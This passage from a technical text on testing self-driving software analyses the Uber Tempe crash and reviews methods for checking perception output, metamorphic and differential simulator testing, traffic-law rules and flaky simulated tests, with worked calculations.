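| 3.8 to 2.7 | vehicle and other, alternating several times | along the left lane or stationary |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane |
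| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

For most of this time, the software alternated between two wrong predictions. Just after reclassifying her, it had no earlier positions to use and predicted that she would stay where she was. When a classification lasted a little longer, it predicted that she would travel along the left lane, as a car or a cyclist would. Neither prediction had her entering the car's path, so the car continued at about 72 km/h (45 mph), slowing slightly only because it was due to turn right at the next junction. The software planned to steer around her 1.5 seconds before impact, but by 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible.

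The software then delayed braking. It treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required a deceleration of more than 7 m/s², or one that built up faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second, without alerting the operator, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber had introduced this delay because it feared violent manoeuvres to avoid nonexistent hazards. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Hard braking could not prevent this one, so 0.2 seconds before impact it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 63 km/h (39 mph).

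The one-second delay probably mattered less than the time lost before it. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that if the car had begun braking 1.2 seconds before impact, within the software's limits, it would still have hit her at 50 to 55 km/h, because the braking force built up slowly. To stop in time within those limits, it had to start braking a little over 2 seconds before impact. At that point, the software classified her as a bicycle and predicted that she would travel along the next lane.

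### Ten detections without a usable speed

Tests that compare a detector's output with labels usually score each frame separately. If the test ignores object types, it passes every frame in which Uber's software reported something at Herzberg's position. If it also compares types, it fails every frame, because the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Neither score would show that her classification kept changing. In *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022) criticise the usual measures for image classifiers because they ignore how one frame relates to the next.

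Suppose a detector processes ten frames per second while a pedestrian walks towards the car's lane at 1.4 m/s, starting 2 metres from it. The detector finds the pedestrian in every frame, with a random position error that has a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. Whenever the pedestrian's classification changes, the system discards the earlier positions, as Uber's software did.

| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
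|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type | vehicle | vehicle | other | other | vehicle | vehicle | bicycle | bicycle | other | other |
| Positions available | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

A single position gives no speed. Two positions a tenth of a second apart give a speed with a standard error of √2 × 0.1/0.1 ≈ 1.4 m/s, which is as large as the walking speed, so the estimate can't distinguish a pedestrian who is standing still from one walking twice as fast. Fitting a straight line through all ten positions would reduce the error to about 0.11 m/s, and the software could then predict that the pedestrian will enter the lane roughly half a second after the last frame. A frame-by-frame test that ignores types would give this detector a perfect score.

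The positions were good enough, but the software discarded them when the object's type changed. After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when its type changes, so that the same ten outputs would produce a usable speed. The harm done by a change of type therefore depends on the software that receives it.

### Comparing outputs over time

A tester can find such changes in classification without labels by comparing a detector's outputs with one another. Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020) call this kind of check a model assertion in *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*. A model assertion can be any function that takes a model's inputs and outputs and returns a score for how serious a suspected error is, or zero if it finds none. This definition covers metamorphic relations, such as requiring the same output after adding noise to an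 image. Checks over time have an advantage over most of these relations because they use the next recorded frame instead of an altered image, so the tester doesn't have to make an alteration look realistic.

To set up a check over time, the developer specifies how to recognise the same object in different frames, which of its attributes should stay the same, and a period T. The tool reports any object whose type changes, or that appears or disappears more than once within T. A car may drive into view, but if it appears, vanishes and reappears within a second, the detector has probably missed it in between, which Kang and colleagues call flicker.

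Kang and colleagues examined 50 random cases reported by each check to see whether the detector had really made an error. It had in 96% of the flicker cases and 88% of the cases in which an object appeared only briefly (95% Wilson confidence intervals of 87–99% and 76–94%). Both results come from a fixed street camera. They also used nuScenes driving data, but its frames were too far apart in time for a flicker check. On those data they tested whether the LiDAR and camera detectors agreed, and 98% of the reported disagreements involved a real error. Other vehicles often hide an object briefly from a moving car, so a flicker check may raise more false alarms there than on the street camera.

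These percentages cover only the errors that the checks reported. The detector had assigned high confidence to some of those errors, so a tester who reviewed only its low-confidence outputs would have missed them.

The tool can also propose corrections, for example by filling a gap with a box averaged from neighbouring frames. Retraining on such corrections raised the street-camera detector's mean average precision from 0.344 to 0.499 without any new human labels. When an object's type is inconsistent, the tool by default changes it to the object's most common type. That would have failed for Herzberg because the software never classified her as a pedestrian, so retraining would have taught the network that she was a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object.

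### Rules in temporal logic

Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about order and timing, such as "always", "within one second" or "in the previous frame". Hekmatnejad and colleagues designed a version for perception and cite the Tempe crash as a reason for it. One requirement is that a newly detected object must receive a type within one second and then keep it until it disappears. On a strict reading, the outputs for Herzberg broke this rule 5.2 seconds before impact, when "vehicle" became "other". If the type only has to settle within the first second, they broke it at 4.2 seconds. Both violations came early enough for the car to brake, but a car can't brake every time an object's type changes. Hekmatnejad and colleagues give the example of a short KITTI recording in which a detector changed a cyclist's type to pedestrian by the third frame. They suggest that a tester who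 finds the rule too strict could require the right type in only four out of five frames, although checking that the type is right requires a label.

Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021), in *PerceMon*, present a tool that checks such rules while the perception software is running. One of their rules, in slightly simplified notation, is

∀i [ (P(i) > 0.8 ∧ M(i)) ⇒ ⊖ ∃j ( j = i ∧ P(j) > 0.7 ) ].

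Here i is any object in the current frame, P is the detector's confidence, and M(i) is true if the object's box is far enough from the edges of the picture. The symbol ⊖ means "in the previous frame". If the detector is more than 80% confident about an object well inside the picture, it must have detected the same object one frame earlier with more than 70% confidence. The condition M prevents false alarms when something enters at the edge, but a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van can still cause one.

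Both rules depend on knowing which detections belong to the same object, and Hekmatnejad and colleagues assume that a tracker supplies this information. In the Tempe crash, according to the NTSB, the software treated Herzberg as a new object each time it changed her type. If it had also given her a new identity number each time, no single number would have changed type, and the rule about types might have missed the problem. The formula above would have caught it, because each new number would have appeared in the middle of the scene without being there one frame earlier. If her number had stayed the same, the output would have satisfied the formula but broken the rule about types. A tester can use both rules, or match objects by position instead of relying on the system's own numbers.

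Balakrishnan and colleagues ran their rules in the CARLA driving simulator, in scenes such as a cyclist crossing a badly lit road. With ten objects in view, a check took less than a millisecond. They measured computing time but not how many of the reported violations were real errors. More elaborate rules can take far longer to check, so Hekmatnejad and colleagues identify a restricted set that a computer can always check in a reasonable time. Their language can also express spatial rules, such as that every three-dimensional box must contain at least one laser point.

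### Objects missing from the labels

The same checks work on human labels, which are also outputs. Hekmatnejad and colleagues ran one of their rules on KITTI's labels as if a detector had produced them, and found mismatches. Kang and colleagues bought labels for 1,000 random frames from the street camera. Of the 469 boxes, 32 (7%) had the wrong type, and a check for consistent types caught only four of those, probably in part because few cars appear in more than one randomly chosen frame. An annotator may also mislabel a vehicle the same way every time it appears.

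An object that nobody labelled has no type to compare. Kang, Arechiga and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions*, look for such objects with a tool called Fixy, which runs a detector over the recording and collects the objects that it follows over time but that have no human label. Fixy then ranks them by plausibility, using the sizes and speeds of objects in existing labels. In one example, a detector finds an unlabelled truck in two frames. The estimated volumes are 44.8 and 45.9 m³ and the speed is 2 m/s, and the existing labels give these values scores of 0.37, 0.39 and 0.21. The truck's overall score is the average of their logarithms:

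(ln 0.37 + ln 0.39 + ln 0.21)/3 ≈ −1.17.

A higher score means the object looks more like a real one that the annotator missed, and a person checks the highest-scoring objects.

Professional annotation companies had labelled both datasets in the study. In the public one, from the ride-hailing company Lyft, 32 of 46 scenes contained errors. The researchers exhaustively audited one 15-second scene from the other dataset and found 24 unlabelled objects. Fixy's top ten suggestions for each object type included 18 of them. Fixy also found a motorcycle close to the car that both the annotators and an earlier internal audit had missed. Other vehicles hid it for all but a fraction of a second.

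Among Fixy's top ten suggestions for the Lyft scenes, 69% were real omissions, compared with 32% for a hand-written consistency check with its reports in random order and 39% with the detector's most confident ones first. On the other dataset, Fixy led the confidence-ordered check by only 76% to 71%, and that comparison used a single scene that had already failed an audit.

Missing labels favour detectors that overlook the same objects as the annotators. Suppose a recording contains 100 objects and the annotators overlooked five. A detector that finds all 100 has five detections marked as wrong, while one that misses the same five gets a perfect score. Training on these labels also makes a network more likely to miss what the annotators missed. Fixy can only reduce the problem, because it can't suggest an object that the detector missed too.

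### Consistently wrong

A detector can satisfy every consistency rule and still be wrong, for example by missing a pedestrian in every frame. If Uber's software had classified Herzberg as a vehicle throughout, her classification would never have changed. The software would have kept her earlier positions, which might have revealed that she was moving sideways, but it would still have assigned her the goal it gave to vehicles, which was to travel along the left lane.

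Kang and colleagues looked for such errors in five Lyft scenes. They excluded every detector error that three hand-written checks had reported, including the check for flicker, and used Fixy to rank what was left. Of its top ten suggestions, 82% were real errors, some with detector confidence as high as 95%. Many were boxes that persisted smoothly from frame to frame but had implausible sizes or speeds. Finding them required knowledge of what real objects are like, which Fixy had learned from human labels.

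### Design and supervision

Consistency checks on recorded drives could have revealed that the software kept changing its classification of some pedestrians, and that a predicted path kept switching between "stationary" and "along the left lane". Other faults were in Uber's design of the software. It did not assign pedestrians outside a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road, and could predict that they would cross only from their speed, and only if it had continually classified them as pedestrians. Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks. A simulated scenario with one such pedestrian could have exposed this design fault, provided that someone had specified that the car must stop.

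The braking delay also worked as intended, so a test against Uber's own specification would have passed it. Uber had switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. With Volvo's system on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 16 km/h (10 mph) in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

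Uber removed the braking delay, added crossing the road as a possible goal and allowed hard braking even when it could only make a collision less severe. In Uber's own simulation, software from September 2018 classified Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. The simulation doesn't show which change prevented the collision, because the new version also recognised her as a pedestrian.

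The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. The operator's phone was streaming a television show, and she spent about a third of the driving time looking down towards it. An attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond. A camera filmed the operator throughout, but investigators found no evidence that Uber had reviewed any of her recordings before the crash. Uber put two people in each test car until autumn 2017, when it gave both jobs to one person. It went back to two people when it resumed testing in December 2018.

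## Testing driving decisions by comparing simulated trips

A collision like the one in Tempe is easy to recognise as a failure, but most driving decisions are harder to judge than detections because several manoeuvres may be acceptable, as with the stopped delivery van. Each action also changes what the car meets next. Suppose braking slightly for a pedestrian near the kerb makes a car reach the next junction two seconds later, just after the light has turned red. The car waits for 40 seconds, and from then on its position differs from that of a car that never met the pedestrian, although neither car has made a bad decision. A tester who compares two trips has to decide which differences matter and when.

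### What the usual simulator checks let through

Most simulated driving tests fail a car only if it hits something, leaves its lane, runs a red light or doesn't reach its destination in time. Testing tools often search for scenarios that cause these failures, for instance by moving other vehicles closer to the car. These checks are easy to automate, and few people would dispute a reported collision, but they miss a lot of poor driving.

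For example, Naziri and Stocco (2025), in *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, describe a near miss in a simulated trip. The tested car crossed the path of a slow vehicle without touching it, so the trip counted as free of failures. When their tool replayed that moment with a faster vehicle, the two collided.

A car that stops needlessly can also pass a simulated test. *Drivora* (Cheng, Briand and Zhou, 2026) describes a driving system that stood still for a long time because it had mistaken a speed-limit sign for a stop sign. A limit on standing time would catch that, but it is hard to set because a one-minute limit would miss a pointless 20-second stop and a 20-second limit would fail cars waiting at ordinary red lights. A car that brakes hard for a vehicle far ahead also passes, unless something hits it from behind.

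### Evolving scenarios and alterations together

Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues (2024) present a testing tool called CoCoMEGA in *Using Cooperative Co-evolutionary Search to Generate Metamorphic Test Cases for Autonomous Driving*. The tool checks metamorphic relations between a trip through an original scenario and a trip through an altered copy. They used it in the CARLA simulator to test Interfuser, a driving system that uses neural networks to combine camera images with LiDAR data. At the time, Interfuser was among the best systems on CARLA's public leaderboard.

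They took 13 relations from earlier research and sorted them into three groups.

| Alterations | Required response | Violations found |
|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian appears at the roadside; a pedestrian appears ahead; a vehicle appears ahead; day becomes night; sun becomes rain | Speed falls by at least 20% | Yes |
| Fog becomes denser or thinner; sun becomes rain or the reverse | Steering stays within one degree | None |
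| While the car is avoiding an obstacle: a change in the car's speed, size or position, in the obstacle's size or speed, or in the number of other road users | Steering stays within one degree | Yes |

Each simulation takes about two minutes, so trying every combination would take too long. CoCoMEGA instead uses an evolutionary search, which repeatedly keeps the most successful tests, recombines them and makes small random changes. It evolves two populations separately. One contains scenarios, each with its own weather, road users and obstacles. The other contains sets of alterations, such as "add a pedestrian here and make it rain". An alteration that causes bad driving in one scenario can then be tried in others.

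In each round, CoCoMEGA pairs members of one population with selected members of the other and simulates the original and altered trips. It scores each scenario and each set of alterations by the worst violation in any of its pairings. If several members are nearly identical, only the best keep their scores, which stops the search from producing many copies of one failure. CoCoMEGA also keeps the highest-scoring member of each population and others chosen to be as different as possible.

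To measure a violation, CoCoMEGA first matches the two speed records in order, allowing for small differences in timing. Otherwise a car that stopped for the same reason two seconds later would appear to have behaved differently. For the slowing relations, the size of the violation is then

E = average of (v′ − 0.8 v),

where v is the speed in the original trip and v′ the matching speed in the altered one. If the car drives at 8 m/s in the original and 7.5 m/s after a pedestrian appears, that pair of speeds contributes 7.5 − 6.4 = 1.1. A positive average is a violation. The average covers only the period in which the alteration should matter. For a pedestrian, that is the time when the car is close to them, but for rain or darkness it is the whole trip.

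Yousefizadeh and colleagues compared CoCoMEGA with random search and with an ordinary genetic algorithm, which evolves each scenario and its alterations as one unit. Each method had ten runs of about 200 simulations. For the slowing relations, CoCoMEGA found an average of 3.8 clearly different violations with E above 1.0, while random search found 2.1 and the genetic algorithm found 1.8. Averaged over all the thresholds they tried, CoCoMEGA found 87% more than random search and 83% more than the genetic algorithm. The other two methods sometimes did better when mild violations counted and the tests had to be very different from one another.

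CoCoMEGA's advantage may come from the measures that keep its tests varied rather than from its separate populations. In another comparison, it found 91% more distinct violations than a version without those measures. Its lead over the baselines was about the same, so without the measures it would probably have done no better than the baselines.

To find out whether the violations mattered, the team showed 50 of the most severe ones to three safety engineers. The engineers rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that each case involved a safety risk, and their average ratings were 4.52, 4.12 and 4.46. These ratings are high, but the engineers saw only severe cases, with the violation highlighted, and no trips without violations for comparison. The ratings therefore don't show how many of the milder violations were false alarms.

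No method found a violation of the two relations that require steady steering in changing weather. Yousefizadeh and colleagues suggest that Interfuser may handle weather particularly well, but a system that ignored the weather would also pass. Li and colleagues recommend tests that force the car to change its behaviour in an observable way. The slowing relations do this, and Interfuser violated them, including in tests where rain was one of the alterations. However, CoCoMEGA can apply several alterations at once, so a violation doesn't show which one Interfuser failed to respond to.

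### Comparing two versions as well as two scenarios

Developers retrain driving systems often, and they need to know whether a new version has become worse. Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach*, adapted CoCoMEGA for this purpose and called the result CoCoMagic. It runs both versions through the original and the altered scenario, which makes four trips, and searches for large values of

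D = |max(E_new, 0) − max(E_old, 0)|.

E_new and E_old measure how much the new and old versions violate the relation. Negative values count as zero because a car that slows by more than the relation requires hasn't violated it.

In one test, the car drove through a junction in clear weather. CoCoMagic then put a pedestrian on the crossing and made it rain. The original Interfuser stopped at a safe distance, but a version retrained on additional data kept its speed and passed close to the pedestrian. The retrained version's violation was 1.14 and the original's was zero, so D = 1.14.

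If the metamorphic relation is sound, checking both versions against it shows that retraining introduced the violation and made the driving worse. Testing only the retrained version would have revealed the violation, but not that retraining caused it. Without the relation, running both versions in the rain would have shown only that they drove differently, not which drove worse.

The combination can also miss failures that both versions share. If both versions fail to slow for a pedestrian and each has a violation of 2.0, then D = 0 and the search disregards the case. CoCoMagic is therefore suited to checking an update but not to deciding whether a system is safe.

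With about 500 simulations per run, CoCoMagic found tests with an average D of 1.55, compared with 1.11 for random search and 1.01 for the genetic algorithm. Because the same test can give different results when simulated again, the team repeated tests with apparent violations. About an eighth of CoCoMagic's apparent violations disappeared.

A search for large differences may produce implausible traffic. To prevent this, the team recorded about 800 situations from Interfuser's ordinary simulated drives, started the search from those and penalised tests that moved too far from them. By their distance measure, the tests were 47% closer to the recorded situations. But the search found 34% fewer distinct differences, and the average D fell from 1.41 to 0.91.

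CoCoMagic also summarises its results as simple rules that describe when the versions differ. One rule was that the retrained system did worse when it was moving slowly and a pedestrian on the left was extremely close. Another was that it did better when moving slowly in very dark conditions. Engineers can use such rules to decide where to start investigating, but the rules don't establish what caused the differences.

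### Relations that good drivers violate

In the CoCoMagic paper, Yousefizadeh and colleagues write that a violation "does confirm the presence of a safety-relevant problem". That is true only if every good driver would satisfy the relation, and for several of their relations, some good drivers would not.

One of them requires the car to slow down at night, by at least 20%. Suppose a car can detect an unlit pedestrian 40 metres ahead in the dark, takes one second to react and brakes at 5 m/s². It can stop in time if its speed v, in metres per second, satisfies

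v + v²/10 ≤ 40.

At 50 km/h, a car needs about 33 metres to stop. A good driver who drives at 50 km/h on this road by day can do the same at night, but the relation requires 40 km/h and so raises a false alarm. On a faster road, the relation can miss a fault. A car that drives at 100 km/h by day and 80 km/h at night has slowed by the required 20%, but it still needs about 72 metres to stop.

The relation should instead apply only if the daytime speed is too high for the distance the car can see at night, and it should then require a speed low enough to stop within that distance, which is about 56 km/h in this example. The distance depends on the sensors as well as the headlights, because LiDAR works in the dark. Once testers know this distance, however, they can apply the formula to the night trip alone, so the relation becomes an explicit rule. If they don't know the distance, they can still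 use the weaker relation that the car should not drive faster at night than by day in an otherwise identical scenario.

Another relation requires the steering to stay the same when the car avoids an obstacle at a different speed. Suppose the car must move two metres sideways to pass a parked van. At 18 km/h, it can follow curves with a radius of 20 metres, with a sideways acceleration of 1.25 m/s². At 36 km/h, the same curves would produce 5 m/s², which is uncomfortable and may be too much for a wet road. To keep the acceleration at 1.25 m/s², a good driver would start moving over earlier and follow curves with a radius of 80 metres. For a car with 2.8 metres between its axles, this reduces the steering angle from about 8 degrees to 2. The relation allows a difference of only one degree, so the good driver would fail the test, while a driver who steered just as sharply at twice the speed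 would pass.

This relation would be reasonable for small changes in speed. In the example, if the sideways acceleration stays the same, increasing the speed by up to about 7% changes the steering angle by no more than one degree. For larger changes, the tester could require that both trips leave enough room beside the van and keep the sideways acceleration below a limit. Matching the steering records in time, as CoCoMEGA does, wouldn't help with these larger changes because the two cars should take different paths.

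The relation about the car's position has a simpler problem. Yousefizadeh and colleagues give the example of moving the car's starting point to another lane, but a car that has to steer around an obstacle in its original lane may have no reason to steer in the new one. They made sure that the original scenario contained an obstacle for the car to avoid. The altered scenario must also contain one, in the same place relative to the car.

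A search that rewards large violations makes such false alarms more common, because it favours scenarios where the relation is most wrong as well as those where the car drives worst.

Comparing the outcomes of two trips, rather than the steering, avoids some of these problems. Gu, Koufos and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems*, run each scenario with and without errors in what the car perceives, and report a violation if the errors lead to substantially more collisions or near misses. This allows the car to choose a different manoeuvre, as long as it remains safe. But the test would miss a car that responded to every error by stopping unnecessarily. Gu and colleagues describe a violation as a sign of inconsistent behaviour, not as a complete oracle.

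### Finding detours in Apollo

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Decictor*, deal with the problem of conditions when they create the tests. They start with a scenario in which a person has confirmed that the car takes the best path. Their tool, Decictor, then changes the scenario in ways that should leave that path the best one. If τ(s) is the car's path in the original scenario s and s′ is the altered scenario, the relation is

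τ(s) is still the best path in s′ ⟹ τ(s′) ≈ τ(s).

For example, Decictor might place two small obstacles on the lane boundaries while leaving the car more than half a metre of clearance on its original path. If the car then takes a longer path, it has made a poor decision, even if it arrives without a collision.

To create such changes, Decictor calculates areas where it can add or move traffic cones and vehicles without affecting the original path. It discards any trip in which the car crashes or fails to finish, because existing tools already find those failures. It compares the path of each remaining trip with the original on a coarse grid of the lanes, so small deviations don't count. A search then favours scenarios in which the car's path, speed, acceleration or direction differs more from that of the original trip.

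Cheng and colleagues tested Apollo with perfect information about its surroundings, so a missed or misclassified obstacle could not have caused a bad path. Starting from six scenarios, Decictor found an average of 63.9 tests in which Apollo took a worse path, compared with 35.4 for the best of nine other methods. Seven of those nine were existing tools, mostly built to find collisions and other safety violations, so they were at a disadvantage. The counts also don't show how many separate faults Apollo had.

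The result depends on whether the original path was still the best, which Cheng and colleagues acknowledge they can't guarantee. A row of cones may leave enough room but be a sign of roadworks ahead, which would be a good reason to change lanes. A vehicle outside the car's path may look as if it is about to pull out. A tester can resolve these cases by reviewing a sample of the reported detours, or by requiring more clearance and allowing only stationary objects.

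Decictor also passes or fails a trip by comparing only the route. A car that followed the best path but stopped halfway for 20 seconds would probably pass, as long as it reached its destination. To catch such a delay, the tester would need a second relation that limits the increase in travel time.

### Traffic laws as explicit rules

A tester can also check a simulated trip against traffic laws, without comparing it to another trip. In *LawBreaker*, Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2022) criticise testing tools that check only whether the car arrives without a collision, since a car could run every red light and still pass. They developed a language for writing traffic laws as temporal logic formulas and a search for scenarios in which a car breaks them in different ways. They wrote out 24 Chinese traffic laws and found that Apollo violated 14 of them in simulation. In 173 of the tests, the car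 broke a law and was in an accident.

In one test, Apollo had reached the stop line when the light turned yellow. Chinese law allows vehicles that have crossed the line to continue, but Apollo hesitated for so long that it drove across the junction on red. An ordinary red-light check would have caught the crossing. The formula for yellow lights also caught the hesitation that led to it:

always [ (yellow light ∧ car at the stop line or in the junction) → within 2 time steps, speed > 0.5 km/h ].

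But writing a law as a formula can change its meaning. The law sets no time limit, so Sun and colleagues chose a limit of two time steps. They also turned permission to continue into an obligation to move. Unlike their formula for green lights, this one makes no exception for when a pedestrian or another vehicle has priority, so a car that stays still to let someone finish crossing breaks the formula even though it obeys the law.

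Another of their formulas requires a car to stop within three time steps if the light turns yellow when the car is no more than 3.5 units before the stop line. If those units are metres, a car doing 50 km/h can't stop before the line, because it needs about 14 metres even with hard braking. The formula would make it stop in the junction, whereas a sensible driver would carry on. The rule should apply only if the car can stop comfortably before the line.

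An explicit rule is a better oracle than a comparison between trips whenever the tester can state what the car must do in a single trip and the simulator records everything needed to check it. Rules about speed limits, red lights and minimum distances all meet these conditions. Checking a rule requires only one trip. It also catches a car that runs a red light in both sunshine and rain, which comparing the car's steering in the two trips would miss.

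The detours Decictor finds are different because both lanes may be legal and the car may keep a safe distance in either. A rule against unnecessary detours would require a tester to define the best path for every new scenario. With Decictor, a person confirms the best path once for each original scenario, and the tool checks the car's path against it in every altered version.

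## Simulated tests that pass and fail on the same scenario

Comparing two simulated trips makes sense only if the simulator produces the same trip twice when the tester changes nothing, and many simulators don't. A test is called flaky if it passes on some runs and fails on others with no change to the software or the test. A driving test can be flaky even if the driving software always gives the same output for the same input, because the simulator may give it different input from one run to the next.

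### Ten runs of every scenario

Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025), in *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, measured how often results change when the same scenario is repeated in two open-source simulators, CARLA and MetaDrive. In CARLA they tested TransFuser++, an end-to-end model that drives using a camera, a LiDAR sensor and a speedometer. They split the 25 long routes of a public benchmark into 128 scenarios, ran each ten times, and counted how often the car broke each of eight rules, for instance by hitting a vehicle or running a red light. The counts differed between runs in 40 scenarios (31.3%). In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator without pedestrians, they ran 200 scenarios ten times each with a small neural network as the driver, and found no differences between runs of the same scenario.

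In one CARLA scenario, the tested car met a red car at a four-way stop. In some runs it crossed safely, and in others it hit the red car. Sometimes neither car could move, and sometimes the tested car drove on after such a deadlock and hit both the red car and a motorcyclist.

The study calls a scenario "potentially flaky" if the number of violations of any rule changes between runs, even if the verdict doesn't. For example, a scenario in which the car fails all ten runs is still potentially flaky if the car hits something once in some runs and twice in others. In the scenario with the most varied results, the car drove through a street barrier in every run, but CARLA reported from zero to five collisions, probably because of a bug in its collision sensor. The driving looked the same each time, so the fault was in the oracle.

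A larger study in 2026, *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems* by Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, used a newer version of CARLA and 220 routes of about 150 metres, each with one dangerous event. Over ten runs, the counts differed in 96 scenarios (43.6%), and 46 of those had three or more different outcomes. In MetaDrive, 3 of 1,000 scenarios were flaky. The rate in CARLA was higher than in the earlier study, but the scenarios and the version of the driving software had changed too, so the increase doesn't show that the simulator had become less repeatable.

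Counts of collisions with other vehicles and of driving much slower than surrounding traffic varied most. Counts for pedestrians and red lights hardly varied on average, but that average covers all 96 flaky scenarios, including any without a pedestrian, where pedestrian collisions can't vary. Ten runs also miss some flaky tests. A scenario that fails one time in ten has a 0.35 probability of passing all ten runs, so the true shares are probably higher than 31.3% and 43.6%.

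### Where the variation comes from

Osikowicz and colleagues recorded every input to the driving software and every command it returned, then looked for the first difference between two runs of the same scenario. In CARLA, runs diverged in all 220 scenarios, and in 217 of them this happened within the first three sets of sensor data. In MetaDrive, runs diverged in 71 of 1,500 scenarios, and in 62 of those the simulator's output changed before the driving software's commands did. The team concluded that most of the variation begins when the simulator sets up the scenario.

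This method finds the earliest difference, which is not necessarily the one that later causes a collision. A few changed pixels in the second frame may be harmless, but they keep the method from finding any later source of variation, so repairing the set-up might only reveal the next one. The team also reports that the similarity between two CARLA runs falls below 10% within 12 seconds. This score is the product of the similarities of all the recorded inputs and commands, about 480 by then, so an average similarity of 99.5% is enough to bring it down to 9%.

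Some variation is deliberate. Simulated drivers may choose their actions at random, and simulators may add noise to camera images. A tester can usually reproduce the same actions and noise by fixing the seed, the number from which a program generates its random values.

Timing is harder to control. Apollo's components run in parallel and exchange messages, and the planner uses the latest message of each kind. If a position report arrives a few milliseconds late, the planner uses the previous report and may choose a different path. *DeFT* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which Apollo drove around a stationary vehicle towards a car waiting at a red light. In most of 20 runs, Apollo stopped behind the waiting car, but in some it pulled alongside, turned left from a lane meant for going straight on, and hit the car.

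Graphics and physics add more variation. CARLA is built on Unreal Engine, a game engine designed to keep the picture smooth. In *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021) ran six scenes at a T-junction 1,000 times each in an early version of CARLA. The vehicles and pedestrians followed fixed routes, and no learned software was involved. When other programs kept the computer busy, or after a collision, positions deviated from the average path by as much as 59 centimetres. With the computer at most 75% busy, and before any collision, the deviation stayed below 1 centimetre. In an earlier trial, 997 of 1,000 runs were practically identical and the other three were off by more than about 10 centimetres. At that rate, a tester who stopped after 100 runs would have seen no such deviation about three times out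 of four.

Osikowicz and colleagues suspect that rounding errors are one reason a simulated test can both pass and fail on the same scenario. Chance and colleagues point out that the same operations in the same order always produce the same error. Both can be right, because parallel processors may change the order from run to run.

### How flaky tests mislead a search

Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured how often the verdict changed between runs and how much the underlying scores, such as the smallest distance to another car, varied. They generated 1,000 random tests for each of four set-ups and 100 for Transfuser, which was slow to simulate, and ran every test ten times. The table shows the share of tests whose verdict changed for each requirement.

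| Set-up | Stay in lane | Keep clear of vehicles | Keep clear of fixed objects | Reach destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, built-in driver | 6.0% | 6.6% | 16.3% | 4.0% |
| CARLA, Pylot (a chain of components) | 1.2% | 6.4% | 0% | 0% |
| CARLA, Transfuser (end-to-end) | 40% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| BeamNG, built-in driver in traffic | 66.9% | 74.4% | 32.8% | 22.7% |
| BeamNG, built-in driver on an empty road | 0.9% | – | – | – |

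The last two rows use the same simulator and driver, so the difference between their results shows that the surroundings matter a great deal. Amini and colleagues also conclude that a chain of components is less flaky than an end-to-end model, but only the lane-keeping results support this.

Many testing tools run each scenario once and build new scenarios from those with the worst scores. Because results can vary between runs of the same scenario, a single run can draw the search towards a harmless scenario or make it drop a dangerous one. Amini and colleagues measured this effect by comparing random testing that ran each test once with random testing that ran each test ten times and kept the worst result. With Pylot, single runs of 1,000 tests found 19 in which the car came too close to another vehicle, and ten runs per test found 66.

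But the second method used ten times as many simulations. At the failure rate of the single runs, 10,000 new tests would have found about 190 failures. New scenarios may therefore be a better use of the time for finding as many failures as possible, while repeated runs help to judge a particular scenario. The study reports a much larger gap for CARLA's built-in driver, where repeated runs found 645 failures and single runs found none. This is hard to reconcile with the table, because if the verdict changed between runs in only 6.6% of tests, most of the 645 must have failed on every run, and single runs would have caught them.

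Discarding all flaky tests would lose real failures. Two of the researchers watched videos of 40 tests with varying scores and found only one that was physically impossible, in which the streets disappeared beneath the car. In others, the car spun around or stayed put after the light turned green.

Amini and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict flakiness from a scenario's settings and the scores of a single run. The classifiers' F1 scores, which combine the share of flaky tests found with the share of warnings that are right, were 85% for CARLA's built-in driver, 82% for Pylot and 96% for BeamNG in traffic. The classifiers predicted variation in scores rather than changes of verdict. This variation affected at least 64% of the tests with CARLA's driver and 68% of those with BeamNG, so labelling every test flaky would have given F1 scores of at least 78% and 81%. For Pylot, doing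 so would have given a score below 60%, so the classifier's advantage there is much clearer.

### What a single pass is worth

If a scenario fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, the probability that n runs all pass is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If a scenario fails one time in ten, the probability that five runs all pass is 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the tester needs 29 runs, the smallest n for which 0.9ⁿ ≤ 0.05. At five minutes per run, that takes almost two and a half hours for one scenario. A scenario that fails one time in a hundred needs 299 runs, or about 25 hours.

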